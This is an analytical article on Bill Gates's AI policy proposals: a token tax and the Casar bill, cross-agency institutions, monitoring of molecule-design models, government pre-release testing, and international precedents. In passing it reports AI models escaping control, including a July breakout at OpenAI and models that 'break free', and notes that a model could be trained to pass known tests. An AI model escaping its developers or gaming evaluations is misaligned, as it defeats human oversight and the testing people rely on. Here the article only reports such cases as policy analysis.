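Both rates rise with unemployment. The bill uses a measure called U-4, which counts the officially unemployed plus people who have stopped looking for work because they think there are no jobs. The starting rates apply while U-4 is at or below 5%. Based on November's figures, it is about 4.2%.

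This trigger is simple but not very accurate. A recession would raise the tax even if AI hadn't caused it. And AI could do a lot of harm without raising U-4, because graduates who settle for worse jobs still count as employed.

The money would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor. The name recalls the Works Progress Administration, which employed millions of Americans during the Depression. According to PRIA's summary of the bill, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, states, local governments, tribes, schools and nonprofits would compete for grants to create jobs in 17 areas, including childcare, housing, infrastructure and local news. The jobs would have to be full-time (at least 30 hours a week) and come with health insurance and 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. A person would have to perform the main duties, so the programme would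 resemble a publicly funded version of Human Reserved.

Gates would spend the money on retraining and the safety net. The bill allows up to a fifth of the fund to be spent on training each year, but Casar thinks relying on training during mass unemployment would be "like offering swimming lessons on the Titanic". He also opposes sending everyone a small basic income, because he thinks Americans want to work.

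Two large unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees, support the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). Representative Ro Khanna of California joined its sponsors on August 20. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

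### Would it save a job?

Consider an employee on $60,000 a year whose work AI could do with $10,000 of tokens. With the employer's payroll tax, the employee costs $64,590. Leaving aside the cost of setting up and supervising the AI, a token tax has to be enormous before it changes the decision:

| Tax on the tokens | Amount of tax | Total cost of the AI | Employer's saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $10,000 | $54,590 |
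| 2% | $200 | $10,200 | $54,390 |
| 10% | $1,000 | $11,000 | $53,590 |
| 100% | $10,000 | $20,000 | $44,590 |
| 546% | $54,600 | $64,600 | None |

A 2% tax would take less than half a percent of the employer's savings. It would protect the job only if the tokens cost more than about $63,300, almost as much as the employee costs.

Even this small effect depends on who bears the tax. Casar (2026) says in *Tax AI to Create Jobs* that AI providers should pay it, not consumers. But if the AI company absorbs the $200, the employer's costs don't change, so the tax gives the employer no reason to keep the employee. If the AI company raises its prices by 2% to cover the tax, the employer pays more, but schools and households may too.

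The tax would not replace the lost revenue either. The government collected $9,180 in payroll tax on this salary and, at a typical rate of 10%, $6,000 in income tax. It now gets $200 from the token tax. If the employer keeps its savings as profit, it pays about $11,400 more in corporate tax, which leaves the government about $3,600 short. The token tax would have to be about 47% to close that gap. If competition makes the employer cut its prices instead, there is no extra corporate tax and the shortfall is nearly $15,000.

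### How much would it raise?

If the leading AI companies together take in $100 billion a year, a realistic round figure for 2026, a 3% tax on that revenue would raise $3 billion. US payroll tax raises $1.7 trillion a year, or $3 billion about every 15 hours.

A token tax would only need to replace the payroll tax revenue lost to AI. But to replace even 1% of payroll tax revenue, or $17 billion, a 3% tax would have to be levied on about $570 billion of AI revenue.

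Casar wants to create jobs as fast as AI eliminates them. If a public job costs $75,000 a year including benefits, $3 billion would pay for 40,000 jobs, in a country that has about 160 million jobs. When AI replaces the $60,000 employee, the AI company earns $10,000 and pays $300 in tax, so employers would have to replace 250 such people to fund one public job. Taxes on AI that replaces nobody would add to the fund, and the rates would rise with unemployment. But if the tax on tokens that replace workers had to fund a new job for each one lost, the rate would have to reach 750%.

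Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, says the tax would raise little if the predicted mass job losses didn't happen. At the starting rates, it might not raise nearly enough even with losses on that scale.

### What happens as tokens get cheaper?

Oren Etzioni points out in his GeekWire column that tokens are rapidly getting cheaper. Stanford's AI Index found that the price of a million tokens from a model as good as GPT-3.5, the one behind the original ChatGPT, fell from $20 in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. Etzioni concludes that a token tax would tie the safety net to "a number that falls every year while displacement rises".

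At $20 per million, $10,000 buys 500 million tokens. If those tokens could do the $60,000 job, this is what each kind of tax would raise before and after the same fall in price:

| | $20 per million tokens | $0.07 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the tokens before tax | $10,000 | $35 |
| 2% of token value | $200 | $0.70 |
| 3% of revenue | $300 | $1.05 |
| 10% of token charges | $1,000 | $3.50 |
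| 50 cents per million tokens | $250 | $250 |

The percentage taxes now raise almost nothing, although the employee has lost the same job and the government has lost the same $15,180. The fixed charge still raises $250, but it rises from 2.5% of the price to more than 700%. It still wouldn't save the job, because the AI would cost only $285 even with the charge. But it would make every cheap use of AI, including tutoring, about eight times as expensive.

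A tax on computing power would also shrink as models became more efficient. In an example from Irwin and colleagues, a model learns to write the same website code with half the computation. A tax on computation would halve, but they say a token tax would stay the same because the number of tokens had not changed. That is true of a fixed charge per token. However, they propose a percentage of the price, and competition would probably lower the price as computation got cheaper, which would reduce the tax too.

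Etzioni is right that a percentage tax would collect less and less for each job replaced, but total revenue could still grow. If prices fell as they did between 2022 and 2024 while people used 1,000 times as many tokens, both spending and tax revenue would rise to 3.5 times their former levels. Customers also tend to move to better models, which cost more, and AI companies' revenue has risen steeply since 2022. Falling prices therefore hinder Gates's aim of slowing automation more than his aim of raising money.

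### Like taxing keystrokes?

Etzioni's main objection, which would apply even if prices stopped falling, is that taxing tokens "is like taxing keystrokes: it measures effort, not displacement". He says pupils learning calculus with an AI tutor use tokens continuously, while a model that replaces a 40-person customer service centre might use relatively few. The tax would then fall most heavily on the uses Gates wants to protect.

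He seems to have picked the wrong example, because doing the work of 40 people usually takes a lot of tokens. If 30 pupils each use roughly 20,000 tokens in each of 180 lessons, the class uses 108 million a year. Forty people who each take about 50 calls a day, 250 days a year, handle 500,000 calls. Even at only 5,000 tokens a call, replacing them takes 2.5 billion tokens, 23 times as many as the class uses.

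His principle is still correct. A programmer whose AI agents use 10 million tokens a day would use 2.5 billion in 250 working days, as many as the call centre. If both used the same model, the programmer's company would owe the same tax as the call centre, even though only the call centre had replaced 40 people. Two call centres could also have the same token bill if one had dismissed its staff and the other used AI to answer night calls that nobody had answered before.

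Supporters' best reply is that the tax can raise money for displaced workers without measuring displacement. Governments pay for unemployment benefits with taxes on employers who have dismissed nobody, and for hospitals with taxes on healthy people. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI taxes should not be only Pigouvian, meaning designed to make people pay for the harm they cause. Casar makes the related point that revenue would grow as companies used more AI, which would tie "the solution to the problem".

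That reply supports a low, broad tax on AI, but not a high one intended to save particular jobs, because a high tax would also discourage the programmer and the night service.

A government could instead tax displacement directly. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists a tax on layoffs and a surcharge for displaced workers among the options. A layoff tax would apply to the call centre that dismissed its staff but not to the one that added a night service. But employers have so far cut young staff mainly by hiring fewer of them, which a layoff tax would not cover.

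### Chinese models and companies' own computers

Etzioni also says governments can't collect a token tax, because models now run on laptops and phones, and on servers in countries that would refuse to take part. He says the tax would therefore fall on people who use American AI services, and "every dollar it adds makes a Chinese model look cheaper".

A 2% tax would give companies little extra reason to switch to Chinese models. Say a company pays $10,000 for an American model when a Chinese one could do the work for $4,000. If the tax applied only to the American model, switching would save $6,200 instead of $6,000. A company that had already turned down $6,000, perhaps for quality or security reasons, would be unlikely to switch for another $200. A 100% tax would raise the saving to $16,000, and many more companies would switch. Etzioni's warning is therefore most serious for tax rates high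 enough to save jobs.

A government could also tax the Chinese model. Irwin and colleagues would tax tokens where the customer is, not where the computer is, so companies couldn't avoid the tax by moving servers abroad. Many countries already do this with VAT on digital services. The foreign seller registers and pays the tax on sales to consumers, and businesses report their own purchases from abroad. The US could stop companies from deducting their spending on foreign AI unless they had paid the token tax. Countries with no major AI company could also collect revenue.

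Countries that tax tokens might face retaliation. When European countries taxed the digital services of mostly American companies, the US threatened them with tariffs. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries introduce a token tax together, because a group would be harder to intimidate.

Open-weight models are harder to tax. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with a powerful enough computer can run a copy. A company that runs its own copy buys no tokens, so there is no invoice to tax. Under the Casar bill, it would still pay the tax if it used the model to reduce workforce costs.

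To apply that rule, officials would have to find out why a company used AI. Larry Summers doubted that they could do this for robots. A company that hired no trainees this year could say it hadn't needed any. The government would also have to know that the model existed. Irwin and colleagues call this a core problem and suggest research into registers of advanced chips and ways to monitor them. Such a register would cover a large company's servers but not an ordinary laptop.

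Employers would again have good reason to avoid the tax only if the rate was high. Few would buy and run their own servers to save $200 a year, but many would do it to save $54,600. Routine work such as answering common customer questions may be the easiest to move to those servers, because a small free model can often do it. So the tax could lose revenue from the jobs that AI can most easily replace.

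### Sparing medicine and education

To exempt medicine and education, a government could look at who is buying, what product they use, or what they use it for.

Exempting certain buyers, such as schools and hospitals, would be simplest. They would give their AI providers a certificate, much as many American nonprofits do to avoid sales tax. But this would also exempt a hospital that replaced its receptionists with AI, and it would not cover a pupil who studied with an ordinary chatbot at home. The Casar bill excludes some research and nonprofit uses, according to PRIA, but many American clinics are businesses, so they might not qualify.

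Exempting products would require a list of approved tutoring or diagnostic systems. The exemption would cover pupils studying at home, but only if they used an approved system, and developers would have a reason to describe general-purpose software as educational. Exempting individual uses would be the most precise method, but someone would have to classify people's conversations with AI, including those about their health.

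A low rate may be the simplest answer. At two dollars per million tokens, the calculus class would cost $216 a year, and a 2% tax would add $4.32. A tax this small needs few exemptions, but it would not protect many jobs.

Irwin and colleagues would exempt far more than Gates. Their tax would apply only to final consumption, such as a person paying for a chatbot, and not to AI sold between businesses. This follows the economic argument against taxing what companies use in production. Korinek (2026) likewise wants AI taxes to distinguish final services from productive investment, in *Future tax policy*. But a company that replaced its accountants with AI would then pay no tax on it, while a student who paid for an AI tutor at home would be taxed, which is nearly the opposite of what Gates wants.

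### Other proposals

Some AI executives had supported similar taxes before Gates's essay. The AI Daily Brief reports that in 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a 3% levy on revenue from AI models. He said it was against his economic interest but called it "a reasonable solution". OpenAI and Anthropic have also proposed public funds to share wealth from AI, according to a bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Neither company answered when Osmonbekov asked whether it supported the new tax proposals.

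Gabriel Weinberg, in *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, proposes a 10% surcharge on token charges. Weinberg founded DuckDuckGo, a search company that uses AI, and says it would be willing to pay. He chose 10% to roughly match the rate employers pay in payroll taxes, but the surcharge can raise less money because tokens can cost less than a salary. The surcharge on $10,000 of tokens is $1,000, while 10% of a $60,000 salary is $6,000. He would put the money in a protected fund for displaced workers now and decide how to spend it later, since nobody yet knows which industries will lose the most jobs. The government would then have money saved before it needed it, as Gates wants.

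Other members of Congress would tax different parts of the industry:

| Sponsor | Proposal | Use of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Bernie Sanders | One-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, giving the public shares in them | Payments to Americans, or as Congress decides |
| Senator Ron Wyden | Tax on data centre operators' receipts, and fewer tax breaks | Partly for displaced workers |
| Senator Elizabeth Warren | Tax on AI companies, based partly on data centres' energy use | Investment in workers |
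| Representative Andrea Salinas | One cent per kilowatt-hour used by large data centres | Public lands, housing, waste clean-up and infrastructure |
| Senator Mark Kelly | Taxes on technology companies | Help with job losses |

Thomson Reuters reports that Salinas expects her tax to raise $1.76 billion a year. Unlike a tax on token sales, it would apply to a company running a free model in its own large data centre. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026) describes Kelly's September plan. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) describes Wyden's October plan for "wage security". The shares in Sanders's plan would gain value if AI companies became more profitable, even if tokens became almost free.

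Critics generally prefer to change existing taxes. Alex Muresianu of the Tax Foundation, a research group that generally favours lower taxes on investment, argues against special taxes on AI in *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*. He favours taxing consumption, reforming unemployment insurance and improving the tax treatment of training. Tracy Gordon and Elena Patel warned in August that a tax on AI "would likely do far less than its supporters hope". In October, Patel and Aparna Mathur reviewed the proposals in Brookings' *Taxing artificial intelligence* (2026).

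The same month, Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group at Vanderbilt University, published his list of 34 options, which range from fees on data centres' water use to taxes on chips, token sales, robotaxis and inherited wealth. He didn't recommend any of them, though he had welcomed the Casar bill in August. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. A tax on tokens or AI revenue would collect money from them immediately. Casar gives this as a reason to prefer such a tax, since employers may replace workers before AI companies make a profit. But unless the law exempted small firms, the tax would take the same share of revenue from a struggling start-up as from a highly profitable company.

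## What institutions does Gates want, and can they be built?

Gates ranks new institutions above the taxes and the reserved jobs. The essay gives few details of the national bodies or the international organisation he has in mind, but his interviews and his December letter to Congress add some.

### One body above the departments

AI affects jobs, security, schools, elections and much else at once, but governments assign each of these to a different department. Gates writes that officials in a labour ministry may understand the job market but not the safety risks, and that a business regulator may understand market power but not how AI affects children. He therefore wants bodies "that can set priorities across government agencies" (quoted in Alexander, 2026, *Notes on Bill Gates’ AI manifesto*).

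US tax policy illustrates the problem. The Treasury administers tax breaks that make machines cheaper, and the Department of Labor pays to retrain workers whom machines replace. Neither department has to consider the other's costs. An office responsible for both the tax breaks and the retraining could compare their costs and recommend a change, but only Congress could change the tax law.

In the essay, Gates wanted national leaders to start by regularly bringing together economists, technologists, business leaders and workers to find out where existing institutions fail. By December, according to Times of Oman's *The stakes could not be higher* (2026), he had asked the US Congress for a single cross-agency body in the executive branch with a clear mandate and real authority. He argued that nobody is clearly accountable while several departments share responsibility.

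### The comparison with September 11

Gates compares the task with the US government's reorganisation after the attacks of September 11, 2001, its largest since the Second World War. He says that reorganisation served only national security, and that AI "will require much, much more".

President George W. Bush first tried a small coordinating office. In October 2001 he put Tom Ridge, a former governor, in charge of homeland security at the White House, but Ridge had little control over the budgets or staff of the agencies he coordinated. In November 2002 Congress passed a law creating the Department of Homeland Security, which brought together 22 agencies and about 180,000 employees the following year.

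The merger also caused problems. The disaster relief agency FEMA lost its independence, which many critics blamed for part of its poor response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Congress's auditors put the new department on their list of high-risk programmes in 2003, and some of its management functions were still on the list in 2025. The FBI and CIA stayed outside the department. Congress did not reorganise itself to match, and in 2004 the department's leaders answered to 88 committees and subcommittees.

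A merger would suit AI even less, because almost every department has some responsibility for it. Ridge's experience suggests that a coordinator needs power over money or rules, but such an office can be small. The White House Office of Management and Budget has about 500 staff but influences the whole government because it reviews departments' spending requests and major regulations. An AI office with similar powers would be a much smaller project than Gates's comparison implies, and Congress could create it much faster than a new department.

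Congress created the department 14 months after an attack that killed nearly 3,000 people, but Gates wants governments to act before a crisis. He seems to doubt that they will. At an Axios event the day before he published his letter, he said he hoped AI-related incidents would get the US to "wake up", Fried reports.

### The White House task force

President Trump has already set up a body that partly resembles what Gates wants. On October 4, 2026, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Trump said it would consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators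 and AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

Those four officials cover security, competition and finance, but none of them runs employment, education or health policy. A president can also dissolve a task force at any time, but abolishing a body that Congress created would take another law. Senators from both parties have asked Clayton to take a comprehensive approach to AI safety, in a letter described in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

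Under central control, officials with enough power to direct every department could also press AI testers to pass a model that the president wanted released, a risk Gates doesn't discuss. Staff at the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models have begun reporting informally to a White House office, which has raised concerns about their independence, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

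Congress could reduce this risk by separating the two jobs. It did this for aviation in the 1970s by making the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, fully independent of the Department of Transportation. An AI office could likewise set priorities while an independent agency tested models and published the results.

### Are the existing agencies enough?

Oren Etzioni thinks new institutions are the wrong place to start. In his GeekWire column, he notes that Gates says they will take years to build but also that there is no time to move slowly. Etzioni says existing agencies can act now: the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate AI that diagnoses patients, the FTC can pursue fraud, and banking regulators can stop banks from refusing mortgages based solely on a model's output. "What we need is for existing agencies to enact the right policies," he told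 ABC News in Hutchinson (2026), *Bill Gates diagnoses problems with AI, but an expert questions his prescription*.

He is right about harms from using AI for purposes the law already covers. American lenders, for example, must give specific reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a model made the decision. A new AI agency would have to develop expertise that banking regulators already have.

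His argument is weaker for general-purpose models. The FDA can refuse to approve a diagnostic product built on one, but it can't stop the developer from releasing the model itself. Agencies that stretch old laws to cover AI may also lose in court, because in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws.

Gates and Etzioni disagree less than they seem to. Etzioni's column ends by recommending that we use the regulators we have "while somebody works on the ones we don't." Congress could tell existing agencies to enforce the law on fraud, lending and medicine now, and give a new agency the power to review models before release. The new agency would have to avoid hiring away the existing agencies' best staff just when they were needed.

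### Monitoring models that can design molecules

Gates gave his most specific rule for dangerous models in his interviews. He told GeekWire that governments should require monitoring of any AI model that can design new molecules, since someone could use such a model to engineer a disease. The rule would cover both free and commercial models, and companies could not avoid it by copying a model elsewhere and removing the monitoring.

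If a model runs on its developer's computers, the developer can monitor how people use it. Software checks each request and passes suspicious ones to a person, who can block the user or call the police. But almost all requests are harmless, so even an accurate monitor can raise far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose scientists make 10 million requests a year to molecule-design systems, and would-be attackers make ten. A monitor that catches 99% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would flag about ten dangerous requests and 10,000 harmless ones.

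Even so, the workload would be manageable. Reviewing the alarms at half an hour each would take about 5,000 hours a year, or the work of two or three people. The same monitor would raise 10 million false alarms if applied to 10 billion requests to general chatbots, and would need about 2,500 reviewers. Gates's idea of focusing on models with a particular dangerous ability is therefore sensible, but general-purpose models may have that ability too.

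"Able to design new molecules" is also a very broad test. Chemists use such models to look for medicines, and most new molecules could not cause an epidemic. A better test might be how much a model helps someone make or spread a dangerous virus or bacterium. Regulators could combine the rule with checks on companies that make DNA to order, because an attacker with a design still has to build it.

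Open-weight models are harder to monitor because anyone who downloads one can run it where no one else sees the requests, and can delete any monitoring software that comes with it. Mandatory monitoring would in practice mean a ban on publishing the weights. Gates seems to accept this. Fried reports that Gates, in his December letter, asks Congress to prohibit the release of sufficiently powerful models in forms that let users remove their safeguards.

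Such a ban would hurt universities, small companies and poorer countries, which use open models because they are cheap and because users can study and adapt them. The ban also couldn't recall models that people have already downloaded. It would help by keeping the next, more capable models out of general circulation, but only if other countries adopted it too.

### Trump's June order

The US currently relies on voluntary testing. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", that encourages but does not require developers to give the government and "trusted partners" early access to their most advanced models (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The government would have up to 30 days with a model before its release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). The National Security Agency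 would run classified tests, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), which calls this the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating such models before release.

The order also rules out a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement" for new models, as quoted in the Miami Herald's *Trump signs voluntary executive order on artificial intelligence*. The White House finalised the details on August 3 but did not publish the document, say what the tests measure or announce a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The document was still secret when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that some lawmakers attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc".

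Gates asked GeekWire what level of danger the government was testing for and what it would do if a model reached that level. "The whole thing seems so empty to me," he said. He was blunter in the interview that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried: "Self-regulation on the most dangerous tool ever invented? No, thanks!"

"Empty" may be too harsh for the testing itself, since early access gives infrastructure operators time to fix weaknesses. The government also has good reason to keep its tests secret, because a company that knew the questions could train a model to pass them. But it has no reason to hide what happens when a model fails. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tests concern hacking, so they would not deal with Gates's example of an engineered disease.

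The government can act more forcefully. In June its intervention took two of the most capable American models offline worldwide for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). That interrupted every use of the models, good or bad. If the rules set out the consequences in advance, a regulator could respond more precisely, for example by delaying a release, allowing only approved laboratories to use a model, or requiring the developer to block one dangerous ability.

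In his letter, Gates asks for more than the order provides. Companies would have to share their safety evaluations before releasing advanced models, and a regulator could enforce restrictions. Companies would also have to report serious incidents, according to *Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people* (Stan, 2026).

### Nuclear inspections

National rules cannot stop a dangerous model from arriving from abroad, so Gates wants an international organisation that combines elements of nuclear inspections, aviation rules and the ozone treaties. He also wants the countries that host the leading AI companies or control important parts of the supply chain to start meeting now.

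Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. They declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors measure it, seal containers, install cameras and take samples. The inspectors aim to detect quickly if as little as eight kilograms of plutonium goes missing, roughly enough for one bomb. The agency can't punish a country that cheats, but it can report the country to the UN Security Council.

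President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There are nine today. Part of the reason is that the United States protects its allies militarily and the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises help with civilian nuclear power. Inspection works because nuclear material is hard to make and can be counted.

Training a leading AI model takes a huge number of specialised chips, which few companies can make, in data centres that use as much electricity as a city. Inspectors could count the chips, but they would also need records of how they were used, since the same chips can train a dangerous model or answer shopping questions.

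The similarity ends after training. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte portable drive. Anyone who obtains that drive can copy the model in hours, which is impossible with eight kilograms of plutonium. Inspectors might detect the training of a dangerous model, but they could do little once it had spread.

The nuclear treaty also does not make its five recognised nuclear powers open their weapons programmes to inspectors, and those five include the US and China, the countries that matter most for AI. A closer precedent is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let the US and the Soviet Union inspect each other's bases. It shows that rivals can accept inspection, but it covered large objects that inspectors could see and count, and it collapsed in 2019.

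### Aviation rules

The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency with 193 member countries, sets common standards for aircraft, pilots and airports. Each country certifies its own airlines, and the organisation audits the national regulators. It cannot ground an aircraft, but other countries can press for compliance by refusing flights. In 2021, for example, US officials found that Mexico's regulator did not meet the international standards, and Mexican airlines could not add US routes until the regulator passed in 2023.

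Flying has become much safer under this system, though much of the improvement came from better technology. A passenger's risk of being killed fell from about one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to about one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Countries cooperate because they want their planes to be able to land in other countries, and because a crash in any country frightens passengers around the world.

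AI companies also want foreign customers, so a group of countries with large markets could refuse models from countries with weak regulators. But officials can inspect a plane when it lands, whereas people can download a foreign model without officials seeing it. This part of the aviation system would therefore work better for commercial AI services than for free models or a government's secret ones.

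AI also lacks reliable tests. Engineers know how much load a wing must bear, but researchers have no comparable standard for judging whether a model might escape its developer's control. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control* (2026) says the newest models are exposing the limits of current testing systems. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by outside assessors they choose.

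Aviation shows the danger of letting companies assess the safety of their own products. American regulators let Boeing's employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and the US followed two days later, after most other countries had. One part of Gates's letter requires a regulator only to read AI companies' safety evaluations, and a regulator that did no more than that could make the same mistake.

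Accident investigation is the easiest part of the system to copy. Under international rules, authorities must investigate serious crashes to prevent more of them, not to assign blame, and other countries learn from the findings. AI companies could likewise share reports of incidents such as the July breakout at OpenAI. Governments could require this even before they agree on which models are too dangerous to release.

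### The ozone treaties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited and then phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, mainly the CFCs in fridges and spray cans. Every UN member has joined, and the world has stopped using about 99% of the chemicals the treaty controls. Poorer countries had about ten extra years to comply and a fund to help them pay.

Members could not trade in the banned chemicals with countries that stayed out. Suppose compliance would cost a country's manufacturers $1 billion a year. If they could still sell to members, they would save that money by staying out. If they instead lost exports that earn $3 billion a year in profit, staying out would leave them $2 billion a year worse off. But if only a few small countries had joined and the lost profit was $500 million a year, staying out would still save them $500 million a year. Trade measures therefore work only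 once enough large markets take part.

Advanced AI chips could give members similar leverage, since a few companies in a few countries make them and the US already restricts their export. Members could refuse chips to countries that rejected the rules. But a treaty without China would be much weaker, because China is developing its own chips. Gates says the US and China will have to cooperate to some extent.

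The ozone treaty had two other advantages. A few companies made most of the CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the replacements. Scientists could also detect violations by measuring the air, which wouldn't work for illegal copies of an AI model. In 2018 they found an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned chemical and traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions soon fell.

AI does have a small number of leading producers, but no one wants to phase it out, because its benefits have no substitute. A ban would have to cover particular harmful abilities, which are hard to separate from the useful ones. A monitored model that people use over the internet could partly replace free models. It would serve many biologists well, though not those who need to keep their data private or can't afford the fees. A fund like the ozone treaty's could pay for access in poorer countries, which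 would fit Gates's concern with fairness.

These precedents also took a long time. Chemists warned about CFCs in 1974, and the first limits took effect in 1989. President Eisenhower proposed a nuclear agency in 1953, it opened in 1957, and the non-proliferation treaty took another 13 years. Aviation was faster. Its organisation started less than three years after the 1944 conference, because airlines wanted to fly abroad as soon as the war ended.

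### How far have governments moved?

Since August, governments have taken up several of Gates's ideas, but mostly as promises and proposals:

| Initiative | What it shares with Gates's plan | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue | Talks between the main AI powers, a channel for incidents | Common rules or inspections |
| Paris Call | Outside testing "where appropriate", alerts about serious incidents | Deadlines, common risk limits, the US and China |
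| UN Secretary-General's appeal | A global framework with independent oversight | Governments' agreement |
| Britain's proposed Manchester Compact | Independent checks, disclosure of risks and incidents | Governments' agreement |
| Three proposals in Congress | A regulator, evaluations, power to block dangerous models | Authority over other departments |

The dialogue between the US and China matters most, since no inspection system would work without both countries. They announced the dialogue after a summit in September, along with the channel for incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). After meeting Xi Jinping again in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Gates wants progress by the time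 Trump hosts the G7 summit next year.

The administration's position is hard to predict. Curi (2026) reports in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* that in early September the administration wanted other countries to follow its AI policy while its own officials were divided.

Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call on November 9. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft but not Google or Meta, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The Paris Call comes closest to aviation's practice of sharing lessons from accidents, but its signatories have no common standards to audit one another against.

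UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries on November 23 to develop a global framework for AI oversight within a year, as Al Jazeera reports in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). All three of Gates's models took longer to set up. Guterres's term ends on December 31, so his successor will have to pursue the plan. Etzioni calls the UN a "cautionary tale" of international bureaucracy, but the aviation agency is also part of the UN, which suggests that an agency's success depends more on its subject than on its parent organisation.

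Britain will promote the Manchester Compact when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office announced the plan on November 30 in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. The committee is close to the national body Gates describes because a prime minister can settle disputes between departments.

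Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three main proposals in the US Congress. Each would put a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make companies get approval before releasing an advanced model, a kind of licensing that Trump's June order rules out. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, comes closest of the three to nuclear inspection because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

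All three would leave stronger state laws in place. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that a House draft published in June by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte would have overridden some of those laws, and that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

A regulator in the Commerce Department could review models, but it would have no authority over schools, taxes or retraining, so Congress would have to create Gates's cross-agency body separately. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. If the new Congress passed it in April 2027, at the end of the 100 days Gates has in mind, they would start in October 2028.

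## Are technology leaders as worried in private as Gates says?

Gates bases his case for compulsory rules partly on a claim that the leaders of the AI industry, who would have to obey them, are frightened of their own technology. In interviews that came out on the same day as the essay, he said that many of them keep quiet about this because they need investors' money.

### What he told each outlet

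Gates told The New York Times that people who understand AI are "very worried" in private, but that few executives will admit it. In the interview, which The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted, he said they warn one another that such talk is bad for "the next trillion dollars we're trying to raise". He told GeekWire that when insiders mention a downside, others complain that they are "hurting our PR". He told Axios, "I don't really know anybody who's not concerned." He named many of the leaders he meant, but Axios did not list them.

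That evening he made a different complaint, telling CNN (2026) that the rest of society had left the discussion to people in the industry who were "sort of disagreeing with each other". Leaders who disagree in public are not silent, but Gates told GeekWire that their public argument doesn't matter because they agree in private. MIT Technology Review focused on his other charge, with the headline "Bill Gates says we've passed AI's danger thresholds. Now what?"

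GeekWire's podcast page quotes Gates as saying that every AI leader he knows is worried, "which is basically everybody but Elon". This more naturally means that Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, is the one leader Gates doesn't know, rather than the only one who isn't worried. That reading fits Musk's 2023 call for a pause in AI development, which Bove (2023) reported in *Bill Gates opposes Elon Musk’s call to pause new A.I. research*.

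### The five thresholds

Gates told GeekWire that people in AI used to describe five thresholds at which the industry would stop and think hard before going further. It would do so if AI made it easier to build a biological weapon or launch a cyberattack, if people became emotionally dependent on it, if it eliminated large numbers of jobs, or if its developers lost control of it. He said, "We're in the process of crossing every single one of those thresholds."

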